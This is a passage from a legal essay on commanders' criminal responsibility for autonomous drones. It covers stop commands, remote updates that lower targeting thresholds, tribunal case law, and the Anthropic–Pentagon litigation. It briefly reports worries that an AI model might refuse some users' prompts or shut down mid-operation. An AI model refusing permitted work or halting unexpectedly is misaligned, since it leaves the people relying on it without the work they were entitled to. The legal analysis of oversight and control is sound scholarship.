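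Being able to ground the swarm is stronger evidence of control than being able to decline to launch it, which is weak evidence. Both give up the whole mission to prevent one crime, but the major can press the switch after he learns that a drone is going wrong, which a commander whose drones have no link cannot do.

Commanders of soldiers have sometimes had to take equally drastic steps. In paragraph 228 of the same appeal judgment, the judges said that a superior who has to use force against his own subordinates does not automatically lack effective control over them, and that using force may even show he is able to prevent their crimes. They mentioned Vahid Karavelić, a Bosnian corps commander who had to attack some of his own subordinates in late 1993. By the same reasoning, a commander who has to order 60 drones to land can still have effective control over them.

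The judges did not treat all force this way. They also asked whether the kind of force Hadžihasanović would have needed to rescue hostages from a group of foreign fighters confirmed that he did *not* control the group. A court might ask something similar if the major could stop the drone only by shooting it down with an anti-aircraft gun. An enemy gunner could do that too, so it would be poor evidence that the major was the drone's superior.

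The passengers' lives depend on whether the switch works on one particular drone. Suppose each drone obeys the order to land 97 times out of 100, and the failures are independent of one another. The major could then very probably have saved the passengers, because the chance that this drone would land is 97 per cent. He could not have counted on grounding the entire swarm, since the chance that all 60 drones would land is only about 16 per cent.

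If the switch makes the drones drop where they are, and they are over a crowded market, pressing it could kill more people than are in the minibus. That would be a good reason not to press it, but it concerns whether the measure is reasonable, not whether the commander is able to take it. An army can avoid most of this dilemma by letting commanders stop one unit at a time, as Adams and colleagues could in their swarm.

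### The ten drones near Bakhmut

The first reported case of fully autonomous drones killing soldiers involved ten drones, and nobody could stop any of them. In June 2026, *New Scientist* published the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company. He had described the attack at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

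Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the attack near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Ukrainian forces put ten quadcopters into what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator Mode" and sent them to the front. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drones killed at least two combatants. Toggweiler adds in *Ukraine*, written for the Swiss news site Watson, that they destroyed a lorry.

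Kokhanovskyy said of the area the drones searched, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying there was no connection to the drones and no video. He also said his company had not repeated the trial. All these reports rest on his account, and he has some interest in making the drones sound deadly because he sells them.

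Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones a swarm. They may have coordinated, but ten drones operating separately could also have killed whatever they found in the same area. The difference would matter if the commander could have sent a stop order to one drone for it to relay to the others, but he had no link to any of them.

Kokhanovskyy's account does not show that the attack was a crime, because enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets. But it is unlawful to attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If the drones attacked everything they found, they would have attacked such a soldier too. Their commander could not have prevented this after launch, so any control he had lay in the choices he made beforehand.

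Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step, according to an earlier article in Small Wars Journal (2026). If that step is to approve each interception, the operator could prevent an attack on an airliner by withholding approval. But if many drones need approval at once, the operator will face the same problem as the captain with 40 targets, and an enemy drone may get through whenever a request isn't answered in time.

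## Software that others update remotely

A captain may know every setting on his drones in the evening, but they may behave differently by morning because someone in another city has updated their software. If the update causes a drone to kill civilians, the captain may have had no say in it, and the person who made it may not have known about the mission. A court therefore has to find out who could have prevented the strike, both through the software and in the field.

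### What an update can change

| What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Target data | A new list of radar signatures, or a no-strike list that omits a hospital | The weapon looks for different objects or avoids different places. A person can usually read the new entries |
| Decision threshold | The weapon attacks at a score of 0.70 instead of 0.90 | The weapon attacks on weaker evidence |
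| Trained model | A new recognition model replaces the old one | The weapon may judge many kinds of object differently, and people need tests to find out which |
| Link or stop function | The abort command now needs a second confirmation | The commander can do less after launch, even though the weapon selects targets as before |

A seemingly harmless change to a threshold can make a drone attack more civilian vehicles. Suppose the drone's software scores each vehicle from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles an army lorry, and attacks if the score reaches the threshold. Engineers test it on 1,000 army lorries and 1,000 civilian buses. With a threshold of 0.90, it attacks 800 lorries and two buses. At 0.70, it attacks 950 lorries and 30 buses.

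An engineer could have a good reason to choose the lower threshold, for example if the enemy has started covering its lorries with nets. But the danger to buses is now 15 times as great, and a captain who reads only that "detection has improved" would not know this.

An update to the stop function affects control most directly. In the earlier example of the electricians, the operator could stop the munition with four seconds to spare. If an update adds a five-second confirmation step, he will be one second too late.

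Updates can also give a commander more control, for example by adding a setting that recognises a red cross. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a commander who fails to install available software that is more accurate may be at fault, because he should have known that the old version was more likely to commit crimes. He therefore can't protect himself by refusing every update.

### Seeing, refusing, delaying and reversing an update

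The sender might be a software unit in the captain's own brigade, a defence ministry that updates every drone in the army, or a supplier that updates all its customers at once. The captain is more likely to have a say in the brigade's updates than in a supplier's, but this depends on the arrangements. A ministry may let each unit choose when to install an update, while the brigade's software unit may install one without asking the captain.

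The captain has to know what an update does before he can sensibly refuse it. He can delay it only if the system will run on the old version in the meantime, and he can reverse it only if somebody has kept that version and his crew has time to reinstall it before the next launch.

A commander's control also depends on what happens if he does nothing. If an update installs itself at 02:00 unless he objects within half an hour, his right to refuse gives him little control on a night when he is asleep.

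Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander may authorise automatic updates in advance, but they say he must exclude any that could make the weapon less able to comply with the law of war. He might, for instance, let security fixes install automatically and hold back anything that affects target recognition. This is good advice, though he may have to trust the sender's description of each update, and one update can contain both kinds of change.

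### Programmers and manufacturers

Buchan and Tsagourias treat programmers as intermediaries between a commander and his weapon, because programmers write the weapon's code before deployment and often have to update it during operations. Whether programmers weaken the commander's control depends largely on whether they belong to the chain of command.

Programmers in the chain of command normally strengthen the commander's control by keeping the weapon working, letting him know what it is doing and adjusting it for him. Their work would interrupt his control only in exceptional circumstances. They are most unlikely to have effective control themselves, because they don't decide when to deploy the weapon, what to attack first or when to withdraw it. At most they influence the operation, which is not enough to make them superiors.

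A programmer outside the chain of command may, in very exceptional cases, share control with the commander. In Buchan and Tsagourias's example, the programmer supplies the scenarios that govern how the weapon operates, while the commander decides when and how to use it and relies on the programming without question. Buchan and Tsagourias think both can then be liable if the other elements of command responsibility are present. This applies only to the person who makes the final programming decisions, not to more junior programmers, manufacturers, developers or the officials who approve the weapon for military use, because none of them has the necessary relationship with the weapon or link to the particular crime.

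The reason given for excluding a programmer inside the chain of command seems to exclude one outside it too, because neither decides when to deploy or withdraw the weapon. The outsider's power is more independent, since nobody in the chain can overrule him. But that independence also makes him look less like a superior, because the Čelebići line of cases requires a position above the perpetrator as well as the ability to stop him.

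Buchan and Tsagourias could answer that a person can have authority in fact without being appointed. If a programmer regularly tells a unit which missions its drones may fly, and the unit complies, he has begun to act as one of its commanders. That would be a good reason to treat him as one, but only writing the scenarios would not be.

Buchan and Tsagourias are probably right to exclude manufacturers in most cases, but not because of the word "manufacturer". A company that sells a drone and has no further contact with it cannot stop it. If the company keeps a live connection to every drone, it may be able to disable one in seconds, but it still lacks a commander's position. Buchan and Tsagourias also point out that ad hoc control in a particular instance is not the effective control the law requires, so a company that once disabled a faulty batch would not become the drones' commander.

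### Control that several people share

Paragraph 185 of the Bemba trial judgment allows several superiors to have effective control over the same forces, while paragraph 190 says that another authority's exclusive control may count against finding that the accused had effective control. These passages seem to conflict, but they are easy to reconcile if a court asks what each person could do. Someone else's power helps a captain's defence only if it left him unable to prevent the crime.

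With software, a person can have exclusive power over one part of a weapon and none over another. For example, a supplier may be the only one who can change a threshold in the software, while only the captain can launch the drone. Each could truthfully say that the other had exclusive authority over part of the weapon, so the court has to identify the power that would have saved the victims.

If the captain and the supplier can each block an update, either can prevent the harm it would cause. But if restoring the old version requires both the captain's request and the supplier's key, the captain can prevent the harm only if the supplier would answer in time. For example, he could not stop a strike three hours away if the supplier's help desk took four hours to reply.

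Buchan and Tsagourias say that the law apportions responsibility according to how much control each person exercised at the relevant time. That may help a judge decide how much each is to blame, but it doesn't settle who is a superior. Someone who did little of the work may have been the only person able to prevent the crime.

### The general whose instruction the gunners ignored

Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav general whose appeal came up earlier, had power over another army's forces that resembled a supplier's power over its customers' drones. According to the ICTY, he became chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, its most senior officer, on 26 August 1993. His army lent officers to the Serb armies in Bosnia and Croatia. These officers served under those armies' commanders, but the Yugoslav army still managed their careers.

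In May 1995 the Croatian Serb army fired rockets at Zagreb, although Perišić had told it not to. The trial judges convicted him, by a majority, of failing to punish those responsible. They also convicted him of aiding and abetting crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica, and gave him a single sentence of 27 years. The appeal judges considered that instruction, his ability to command and discipline the lent officers, and other evidence. They concluded that the prosecutors had not proved that he had effective control over the officers involved in the shelling, and acquitted him of all charges.

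Perišić resembled a software supplier in one respect, which is that he could affect the officers' long-term prospects without running their operations. A supplier can train a drone's recognition model and maintain it for years while someone else chooses where the drone flies. His case is a reason not to treat this kind of support as command. It also suggests that a supplier has little control if an army ignores its request not to use the software in a certain way.

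But an officer who received Perišić's instruction could disregard it, whereas a drone that receives a new threshold will normally apply it. A supplier may therefore have much more power to prevent a particular strike than Perišić had. However, the lent officers still belonged to his army, so he was at least arguably their superior, while a supplier usually has only a contract with the army that buys its drones. Because of these differences, his acquittal doesn't settle how a court should treat a supplier.

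Perišić's case also differs from a supplier's because the charge over Zagreb concerned only an alleged failure to punish, which made his power over careers and discipline central. A supplier's power matters only if it could have prevented the strike.

### The update at 02:00

Suppose an update reaches a captain's drones at 02:00 and lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70. At 04:40 his crew launches one to look for army lorries on a road the enemy uses before dawn. The drone has no link, and at 05:00 it destroys a bus taking workers to a bakery.

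If we again assume that a machine can be a subordinate and that the strike counts as a crime, the prosecutor first has to show that the drone would have spared the bus under the old threshold. It would have done so if the bus scored 0.78. If the bus scored 0.93, the drone would have attacked it under either threshold, and the power to refuse the update would not have saved anyone.

The score may be lost because the drone has blown itself up, but investigators can use the tests to estimate whether the old threshold would have saved the bus. Every bus that scores at least 0.90 also scores at least 0.70, so the two buses the software attacked under the old threshold are among the 30 it attacked under the new one. Under the old threshold, it would have spared the other 28. If this bus was like the ones in the tests, there is about a 93 per cent chance that the old threshold would have saved it.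 This estimate doesn't work when an update replaces the whole model, because the new model may spare some buses that the old one would have hit. Investigators would then have to run both versions on similar images, which they could do only if somebody had kept the old one.

The answer to who could have prevented the strike depends on how the army arranged its updates:

| Arrangement | Who could refuse or reverse the update | Who could ground the drone before launch |
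|---|---|---|
| The captain approves each update and can restore the old version in ten minutes | The captain | The captain |
| A software unit installs updates on the brigadier's orders | The brigadier | The captain and the brigadier |
| The supplier sends updates through a ministry server | The supplier, and the ministry official in charge of the server | The captain and the officers above him |
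| The supplier updates the drones directly and can disable them | The supplier | The captain, the officers above him and the supplier |

The first arrangement gives the strongest evidence against the captain. He could have restored the old threshold and still sent the drone after the lorries, so he had power over the crime itself and not just the launch. If nobody told him about the change, there is reason to doubt that he knew or should have known of the danger, but not that he was able to prevent the crime.

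In the second case, the brigadier had that power through the software unit. The captain could only have kept the drone on the ground, which is weak evidence of control if it meant giving up the attack. But suppose he read the notice at 02:00 and the lorries were going to use the road until 07:00. He could have postponed the attack for an hour while his crew asked the brigadier about the new threshold or tested it on old footage. He might also have moved the search area away from the bus route. Either option would be better evidence of control than only being able to cancel the attack.

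The ministry official in the third arrangement could have blocked the update, but he is not necessarily anyone's superior. He may be one if he is an officer with authority over the drone units. A technician who only looks after the server is not a superior, and neither is the supplier in the fourth arrangement, no matter how well its switch works.

Now suppose the drone takes off at 01:50 for a patrol of more than three hours and receives the update in flight, over a satellite connection that only the supplier can use. The captain chose the higher threshold himself before launch to limit what the drone could attack, but the supplier removes it ten minutes after takeoff. Limits set before launch can extend a commander's control only while they remain in force, so the captain could set every limit carefully and still be unable to save the bus.

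If Spadaro is right that machines cannot be subordinates, the court has to look for a guilty person. Suppose a programmer in the brigade's software unit lowered the threshold because he wanted the drones to hit buses. His superior is the brigadier, who can discipline him. The captain can ground the drones but has no authority over the programmer, so he is not his superior. The captain might still be an accomplice if he knew of the plan and launched anyway. If the programmer worked for the supplier, his civilian manager might be his superior through control over him, even if the company had no effective control over the weapon. Command responsibility extends to civilians, but under stricter conditions.

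### Tests and legal review after a change

Armies can review and test a weapon again after an update. Additional Protocol I, in Article 36, requires the states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to these reviews, extends this to existing weapons that an army modifies in a way that alters their function. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, to check that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features.

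A new recognition model plainly deserves another review. The change to the threshold is a harder case, because engineers may regard changing one number as adjusting a setting rather than modifying the weapon, even though the drone now attacks vehicles it would not have attacked the day before. A sensible rule would require a review when an update substantially changes the weapon's behaviour, even if it changes little of the code.

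Commanders also have good reason to want updates quickly. If the enemy has found a way to fool the old software, a month-long review leaves crews with drones that don't work or that hit the wrong things. An army could partly solve this by letting a unit test smaller changes on stored images overnight and requiring a full legal review only for larger ones.

Review matters for control because it lets someone hold an update back, though that person is more likely to be a ministry lawyer or a testing official than the captain. If the army's rules require a review but the supplier can update the software without one, the reviewer has the authority to hold an update back but cannot enforce it.

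### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute provides some of the best evidence of what a supplier can do to deployed military software. Anthropic, an American company, makes the AI model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. In March 2026 the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

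Emil Michael, an under secretary, justified this in a four-page memorandum, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. If he was right, the company would have had the same kind of power as the supplier in the fourth version of the 02:00 case.

The evidence did not support him. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The company cannot see what the department's users type into the model. It cannot patch a model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. The department and outside cloud providers test each new model on prompts that imitate real tasks before anyone approves it for use.

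The government stopped defending the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that a future model might contain a hidden change. Lin replied that the department decides when to deploy future models. By that account, the department, as the customer, can refuse an update, but an officer whose unit uses the model may have no part in the decision.

Anthropic's restrictions were also purely contractual, since the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 its leaders had suggested that the department call them in real time to ask for exceptions, which he described as an approval role in operations. Even if the department had agreed, an officer could have ignored a refusal and the model would have kept running. Under the Čelebići test, such a veto is closer to a formal title than to a material ability.

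A court would also have to establish which version of the software was running before deciding what the supplier could do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene. The version for national security users only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, were using the commercial version, and it refused some of their prompts.

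Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department won a separate case, under a different law, by two votes to one in the federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail. A model trained to refuse certain tasks can do this even if the supplier has no access to it during the operation.

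Whether a shutdown would weaken a commander's control depends on what the software was doing. If it was selecting targets, the attacks would presumably stop. But if it was helping an operator watch forty drones that could carry on without it, the operator might fail to notice one diving at a bus.

Katsas had raised a better objection to relying on the fact that today's model is fixed. At the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said it hardly mattered whether the judges considered the current model or the one everyone would need in three months, because AI would be totally different by then. A customer can refuse the next version for a while, but the supplier's influence grows as the old one gradually becomes less useful.

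NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. If that is right, the department may be able to refuse an update but not see what is wrong with it. Testing can show how a new model treats 10,000 pictures of buses, but it may miss a fault that appears only in fog. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its own tests would fail to find vulnerabilities.

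The litigation is still open, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a request of 13 October for the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. None of these judges was applying command responsibility, so the record is useful here for its facts about access and testing.

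A customer can also drop its supplier. Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the trade publication MeriTalk reports that by June 2026 the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. The ability to leave gives an army considerable power over a supplier in the long run, but it would not have helped anyone between 02:00 and 05:00.

### Starlink in Ukraine

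A supplier has more power when the army depends on a service that the supplier operates. Ukrainian forces use Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, for communications and to steer some of their drones. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted coverage near Crimea for an attack by sea drones on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, but Musk refused to provide it. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off, then corrected this after Musk said it had never been on.

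If there was never any coverage, a commander can find that out before launch and plan for a weapon he cannot reach. But if somebody cuts the connection during the mission, he loses an abort command he was counting on.

Russian forces used Starlink terminals too, including on drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off many Russian terminals. SpaceX could therefore stop some Russian drones from reaching their targets, perhaps in some cases more easily than a Russian officer could, although it was not the superior of the soldiers who used them.

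## Control that a commander loses or gives away

A commander can lose control to a supplier or an enemy, give it up himself, or use a force that he was never able to control. Bosnian army officers used such a force in 1993. Prosecutors are likely to argue that anyone who chooses to use a dangerous force, including an autonomous weapon, must answer for what it does. The judgment in the Bosnian case addresses that argument.

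### The El Mujahedin detachment

Enver Hadžihasanović commanded the Bosnian army's 3rd Corps for about a year, until 1 November 1993. Foreign Muslim fighters, the mujahedin, had fought alongside his troops since the second half of 1992, and on 13 August 1993 they officially became a unit, the El Mujahedin detachment. That October, members of the detachment kidnapped civilians, held them at a camp in Orašac and murdered one of them, Dragan Popović.

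Trial judges convicted Hadžihasanović of failing to prevent the murder and the cruel treatment of the hostages. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura* (2008), the appeal judges overturned these convictions because no reasonable court could have concluded that the evidence proved his effective control over the detachment. The trial judges had also found that the detachment was formally under his authority, but the appeal judges did not decide whether that was correct, since formal authority would not have been enough to establish effective control.

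There was some evidence of control. In September and October the detachment fought within a framework that the corps had set. It carried out an order of 6 September that placed it under one of the corps' formations. In October its representatives told another commander that they were ready to fight for him but believed they needed an order from the corps.

But the detachment had refused a similar order on 28 August. It had a separate camp, and officers had to send negotiators to find out whether it would join an operation. It sometimes left the battlefield without reporting what had happened there. Fikret Čuškić, a brigade commander, testified that during one operation its members acted independently of the plan, which caused heavy losses in his unit. He thought his unit had 16 dead and 78 wounded that day.

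The kidnappings damaged the prosecutors' case on control more than any other evidence. On 15 October members of the detachment seized six Croat civilians, although the corps had explicitly warned them not to. Officers threatened to attack the detachment unless it freed the civilians, and it responded by seizing five more people on 19 October. The corps ordered their release on 20 October, but by 21 October Popović was dead. Another hostage soon went free, most probably because Muslim clerics had put pressure on the kidnappers. The detachment also seized one of the corps' own soldiers for drinking alcohol. His brigade got him back only by threatening, through the mufti of Travnik, to attack the camp.

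The appeal judges reasoned that real subordinates would have obeyed the order to release the hostages, making negotiators and clerics unnecessary. This is slightly overstated, because real subordinates sometimes disobey, as Strugar's troops did at Dubrovnik. But those troops obeyed him when it was important to him, while the detachment ignored the corps even under threat of attack.

The appeal judges upheld Hadžihasanović's conviction over the abuse of prisoners at a music school in Zenica by soldiers he did control. They also overturned some of his other convictions, and IWPR's *Bosnian Commanders' Jail Terms Cut* reports that they reduced his sentence from five years to three and a half.

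### Profit, elimination and force

The trial judges had pointed out that nothing forced the corps to use the detachment in combat. They wrote that by using it, the corps's commanders "accepted all the consequences of their decisions" and assumed full responsibility for them. In paragraph 213, the appeal judges accepted that benefiting from such a force might lead to "some form of responsibility", if prosecutors set it out properly in the indictment. But they did not think that benefiting from the detachment helped to show that Hadžihasanović had effective control over it.

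The trial judges had also relied on the absence of any other authority over the detachment. The appeal judges rejected this argument from elimination in paragraph 217. They also doubted its premise, since clerics had twice influenced the detachment when the corps' orders had failed.

A commander's use of force against a group can be evidence for or against effective control over it, depending on the facts. The judges gave this reason in paragraph 228 when they rejected Hadžihasanović's argument that a commander who can stop a group only by attacking it cannot have effective control over it. Their example was Vahid Karavelić, who attacked some of his own men. According to a passage from the appeal hearing in IRMCT's *Use of force*, he first went to the president of Bosnia to get authority for the attack.

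The difference was partly the scale of force required. To rescue the hostages, Hadžihasanović would have had to launch a full military attack on a camp whose occupants had automatic rifles and rocket launchers, and the hostages might have died. The judges compared this to rescuing hostages from an enemy. They added that, whether or not the attack was feasible, the detachment was not subordinate to the corps. So being able to overpower a group does not by itself make a commander its superior.

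### Shooting down one's own drone

Suppose a colonel sends a drone with no stop command to patrol a valley for six hours and attack enemy lorries. In the third hour, an observer reports that the drone has destroyed a bus and is following another. The colonel has a radio jammer and an anti-aircraft gun. Assume again that a machine can be a subordinate and that its attack can count as a crime.

The drone may have destroyed a dozen lorries for the colonel that week, and nobody made him use it. Under paragraph 213, neither fact shows that he can stop it from attacking the second bus. Even if nobody else can stop it, under paragraph 217 this does not show that he can.

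His ability to use force is better evidence, although its value depends on how the drone works. If its makers designed it to land when it loses satellite navigation, the jammer works much like a stop command. If it finds its way by comparing the ground with stored images, the jammer will probably do nothing.

The colonel's position may give him advantages in shooting down the drone. An enemy crew could shoot it down too, which makes the gun look like the sort of force one uses against an enemy. Suppose, though, that an enemy crew that has to find the drone by radar would hit it 30 times out of 100, while the colonel's crew, which has the flight plan, would hit it 85 times. Most of his ability to save the second bus then comes from being the drone's commander. He would lose this advantage if the drone chose its own route and the flight plan did not show where it was.

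The comparison with the detachment is also imperfect. The corps would have had to fight armed men who were likely to resist, and its need to do so was evidence of their independence. A drone may follow every setting it has and be impossible to recall only because it was built without a receiver, so the need to attack it is not necessarily evidence of independence.

A court should therefore look at how well the colonel controls the drone apart from his ability to shoot it down. If the drone reliably stays in its area, nearly always attacks the right kind of target and lands on time, shooting it down is an exceptional measure against something he otherwise controls, and Karavelić is the better comparison. If it often leaves its area and only the gun has ever stopped it, his case is closer to Hadžihasanović.

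The gun also has to be in range while there is still time to save the passengers. If it is two hours away by road, it gives the colonel no control over the attack on the second bus.

### When an existing means of control fails

The prosecutors in the Hadžihasanović case argued that once a commander has a stable basis of control, he keeps it even if he has no reasonable way of preventing a particular crime. The appeal judges found that Hadžihasanović had no such basis, so this argument did not help the prosecutors.

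The argument makes good sense for an ordinary brigade. It would be strange if a general stopped being his soldiers' superior whenever a radio broke and regained that position when the radio was working again.

When the link to a drone fails, the captain's control depends on what still works. He keeps any control that comes from limits he set before launch, but if the link was his only means of protecting a particular bus, there is no longer a stable basis for finding that he had control over that strike. A record of a hundred successful recalls shows that he had control on those occasions. It can also support an inference that a recall would have worked this time, unless there is evidence that the link was down.

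### Why a commander might prefer a weapon he cannot stop

If a commander is liable only for crimes he was able to prevent, he has an incentive to use a weapon he cannot stop, because it seems to make him safer from prosecution.

Suppose two armies use the same drone, which occasionally mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. The northern army buys the version with a stop command, and the southern army buys the version without one. Each army flies 1,000 missions. The southern drones hit ten buses. The northern drones would have hit ten as well, but their crews stop eight attacks. The other two attacks go ahead because an officer has left the console unattended.

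The northern army saved eight of the ten buses, and one of its officers may now face prosecution over the other two. Under the Rome Statute, it may be enough that he should have known what was happening. The southern officers could not have stopped any of the ten attacks after launch. If no available setting would have spared the buses either, a court has no basis for finding that they had effective control.

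An attentive northern officer has little reason to fear prosecution, because he can avoid liability by pressing the button. Armies also want a stop command to protect their own forces, since a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may mistake one of their trucks for an enemy's. Fear of prosecution is therefore unlikely to decide what most armies buy.

Armies also have good military reasons to leave out the link. A drone that does not need to communicate keeps working under jamming, and one that does not transmit is harder to find. *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article by the US Army lawyer Miller, lists the ability to operate under jamming among the main advantages of weapons with no human in the loop. These reasons make it very hard for a prosecutor to prove that anyone bought such a drone to avoid liability. Even without that motive, an army may end up buying weapons that nobody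 can stop if the law gives its officers no reason to object.

The incentive to give up control is weaker for a commander who is sure that his drones will hit buses, because he may be guilty as a perpetrator. It matters most for a commander who only thinks they might, because recklessness is not enough to make him a perpetrator. If he had kept the means to stop the drones, he could have been liable under command responsibility, which has a lower standard of knowledge.

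This problem is older than autonomous weapons. A general who wants a village cleared can use a militia he cannot discipline, then truthfully say that he could not discipline it. But a militia that ignores his orders makes it harder for him to win battles, as Čuškić found. A drone without a communications link may have no such disadvantage, and may even work better.

### Blaming him for the earlier choice

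Many legal systems have an answer for people who make themselves incapable. A driver who passes out drunk cannot brake for a child in the road, but he was sober when he decided to drink before driving, and the law can blame him for that. A prosecutor might say the same about the commander:

1. When he fielded the weapon or switched off its link, he was free to do otherwise.
2. He knew, or should have known, that he would then be unable to stop an unlawful strike.
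3. So he cannot use his inability as a defence.

The trial judges came close to this argument in their remark about the El Mujahedin detachment, but paragraph 213 is a serious obstacle to it. The corps had chosen to use a force it could not restrain, and the appeal judges held that this choice did not support a finding of control. The same reasoning weakens the claim that a commander had control because he could have declined to launch. If the southern army's drones never had a stop command, its officers are in much the same position as Hadžihasanović. They may well be at fault for using the drones, but that fault does not give them the ability to prevent the strikes.

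Paragraph 213 does not settle the case of a commander who had control and gave it up. Suppose a captain has a drone with a working link. At 10:00 he switches the link off so that the enemy cannot trace the signal, and at 10:20 the drone destroys an ambulance.

If a scout had told the captain at 09:50 that the drone was following ambulances, the prosecutor would not need a theory of earlier fault. At 10:00 the captain would have had both the power to stop the drone and a warning that he needed to. The strike was then only 20 minutes away, so a court could reasonably regard it as "about to" happen. Instead of taking measures to prevent the crime, he gave up his power to stop the drone by switching off the link.

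If the scout's report arrived at 10:05, the captain had control of the weapon at 10:00 but no longer had it when the warning came. To convict him, a prosecutor has to combine the earlier control with the later warning. The analogy with a drunk driver gives this little support, because legislatures have usually made drunk driving an offence in itself, whereas neither the Yugoslavia tribunal's Statute nor the Rome Statute makes it an offence to give up control of a weapon. In its 2003 decision on Kubura, the tribunal also held that the accused must have the benefit of any doubt about customary law.

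The standard of knowledge narrows this gap. Under the Rome Statute, the prosecutor could argue that the captain should have found out about the ambulances before he switched off the link, for example by reading the previous day's reports. If so, he was at fault while he still had control, and he is liable on ordinary principles. Only a captain who had no reason to suspect anything at 10:00 falls outside the rule, and it is hard to say what such a captain did wrong.

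This also suggests how to treat an impediment that a commander created himself, a question the *Popović* appeal judgment left open. A court should ask what he was able to do, and what he knew or should have known, when he switched the link off. It should not pretend that the link was working at 10:20 to punish him for switching it off.

If a weapon never had a stop command, prosecutors have to rely on something other than command responsibility. Depending on the facts, they may be able to charge the commander with launching an indiscriminate attack, committing another crime, or being an accomplice. A military court may also be able to try him for neglecting his duties. The Rome Statute has no offence of fielding a weapon that nobody can stop, though such an offence would describe his fault more accurately.

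### Defining meaningful human control by what a commander must do

Since a criminal court cannot give a commander control he never had, many governments and lawyers want rules that require control in advance. They usually call this "meaningful human control". But Miller points out that some states may take the phrase to mean that a person directly controls everything the weapon does, while others may take it to mean that the weapon carries out the commander's intentions.

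Miller's solution is to define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs in order to do what the law of war already requires of her. A commander is responsible for her troops without controlling each pull of the trigger, so a weapon does not have to let her control each shot either. But its designers have to make three things possible:

- She can understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to her troops.
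- She can limit at least when and where it operates.
- She can have someone find out why it did something unexpected.

Miller's main example is a weapon that hunts tanks and is slightly worse than a person at telling them from civilian vehicles. The commander could restrict it to stretches of road far from any town and to times of light traffic, and put up roadblocks to keep drivers away. Nearer a town, she might also need a list of places that the weapon must not attack. If it cannot reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, she would need a person to approve or supervise its attacks.

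A weapon that meets Miller's minimum would give a commander the material ability to prevent some crimes, such as the earlier strike on the family on the tractor, but not the strike on the ambulance that drove into the permitted area. Investigating that strike would help her prevent the next one.

Miller's proposal for dealing with jamming would give the commander more control. If a mission requires human supervision, the weapon may need a setting for what it does when it loses contact. The commander could set it to continue if the mission would be lawful without supervision. Otherwise, she would have to set it to stop attacking. If the weapon has no such setting, she should plan as if nobody will be supervising it.

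This setting would do much to solve the incentive problem. A commander whose drone has it cannot simply blame the jamming, because she could have set the drone to stop attacking when it lost the link and still used it wherever the link worked. But if the drone waits 30 seconds before it treats the link as lost, it can still complete a 20-second dive. In a valley where the enemy jams everything, a drone with this setting would attack nothing, so choosing the setting would be much the same as cancelling the mission.

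Miller also says that a commander may be criminally liable if she failed to take the measures needed to prevent the weapon from using force inappropriately. This skips proof of effective control, because Miller reasons from the commander's duties to the control she ought to have. That is a good way to write a specification for engineers, but a court cannot infer that a commander had a stop command from the fact that the law of war would have required one.

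### Dynamic diligence

The American legal scholar Peter Margulies also starts from command responsibility, but puts more weight on what happens after an army fields the weapon. His standard, "dynamic diligence", would require a command structure staffed by people who understand the weapon and its risks. They would regularly assess what it does, and adjust both the weapon and how people work with it. They would also keep its limits flexible, including those on time, distance and expected harm to civilians.

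Dynamic diligence is most clearly useful for a weapon that changes. If a drone learns from each mission, or its supplier updates it every month, a commander who relied on the original tests would soon have outdated information. Under dynamic diligence, someone who can change the drone's settings would be looking at the latest results.

Such a commander would usually have the material ability to prevent the second unlawful strike, and sometimes the first. Suppose the weekly assessment shows that the drone has begun to confuse ambulances with troop carriers. The officers could tighten its settings before the next flight, or keep it off the roads to the hospital. They would also find it hard to deny knowing about the problem. But if the fault first appears while the drone is flying without a link, the next assessment will come too late to protect the people the drone attacks on that flight.

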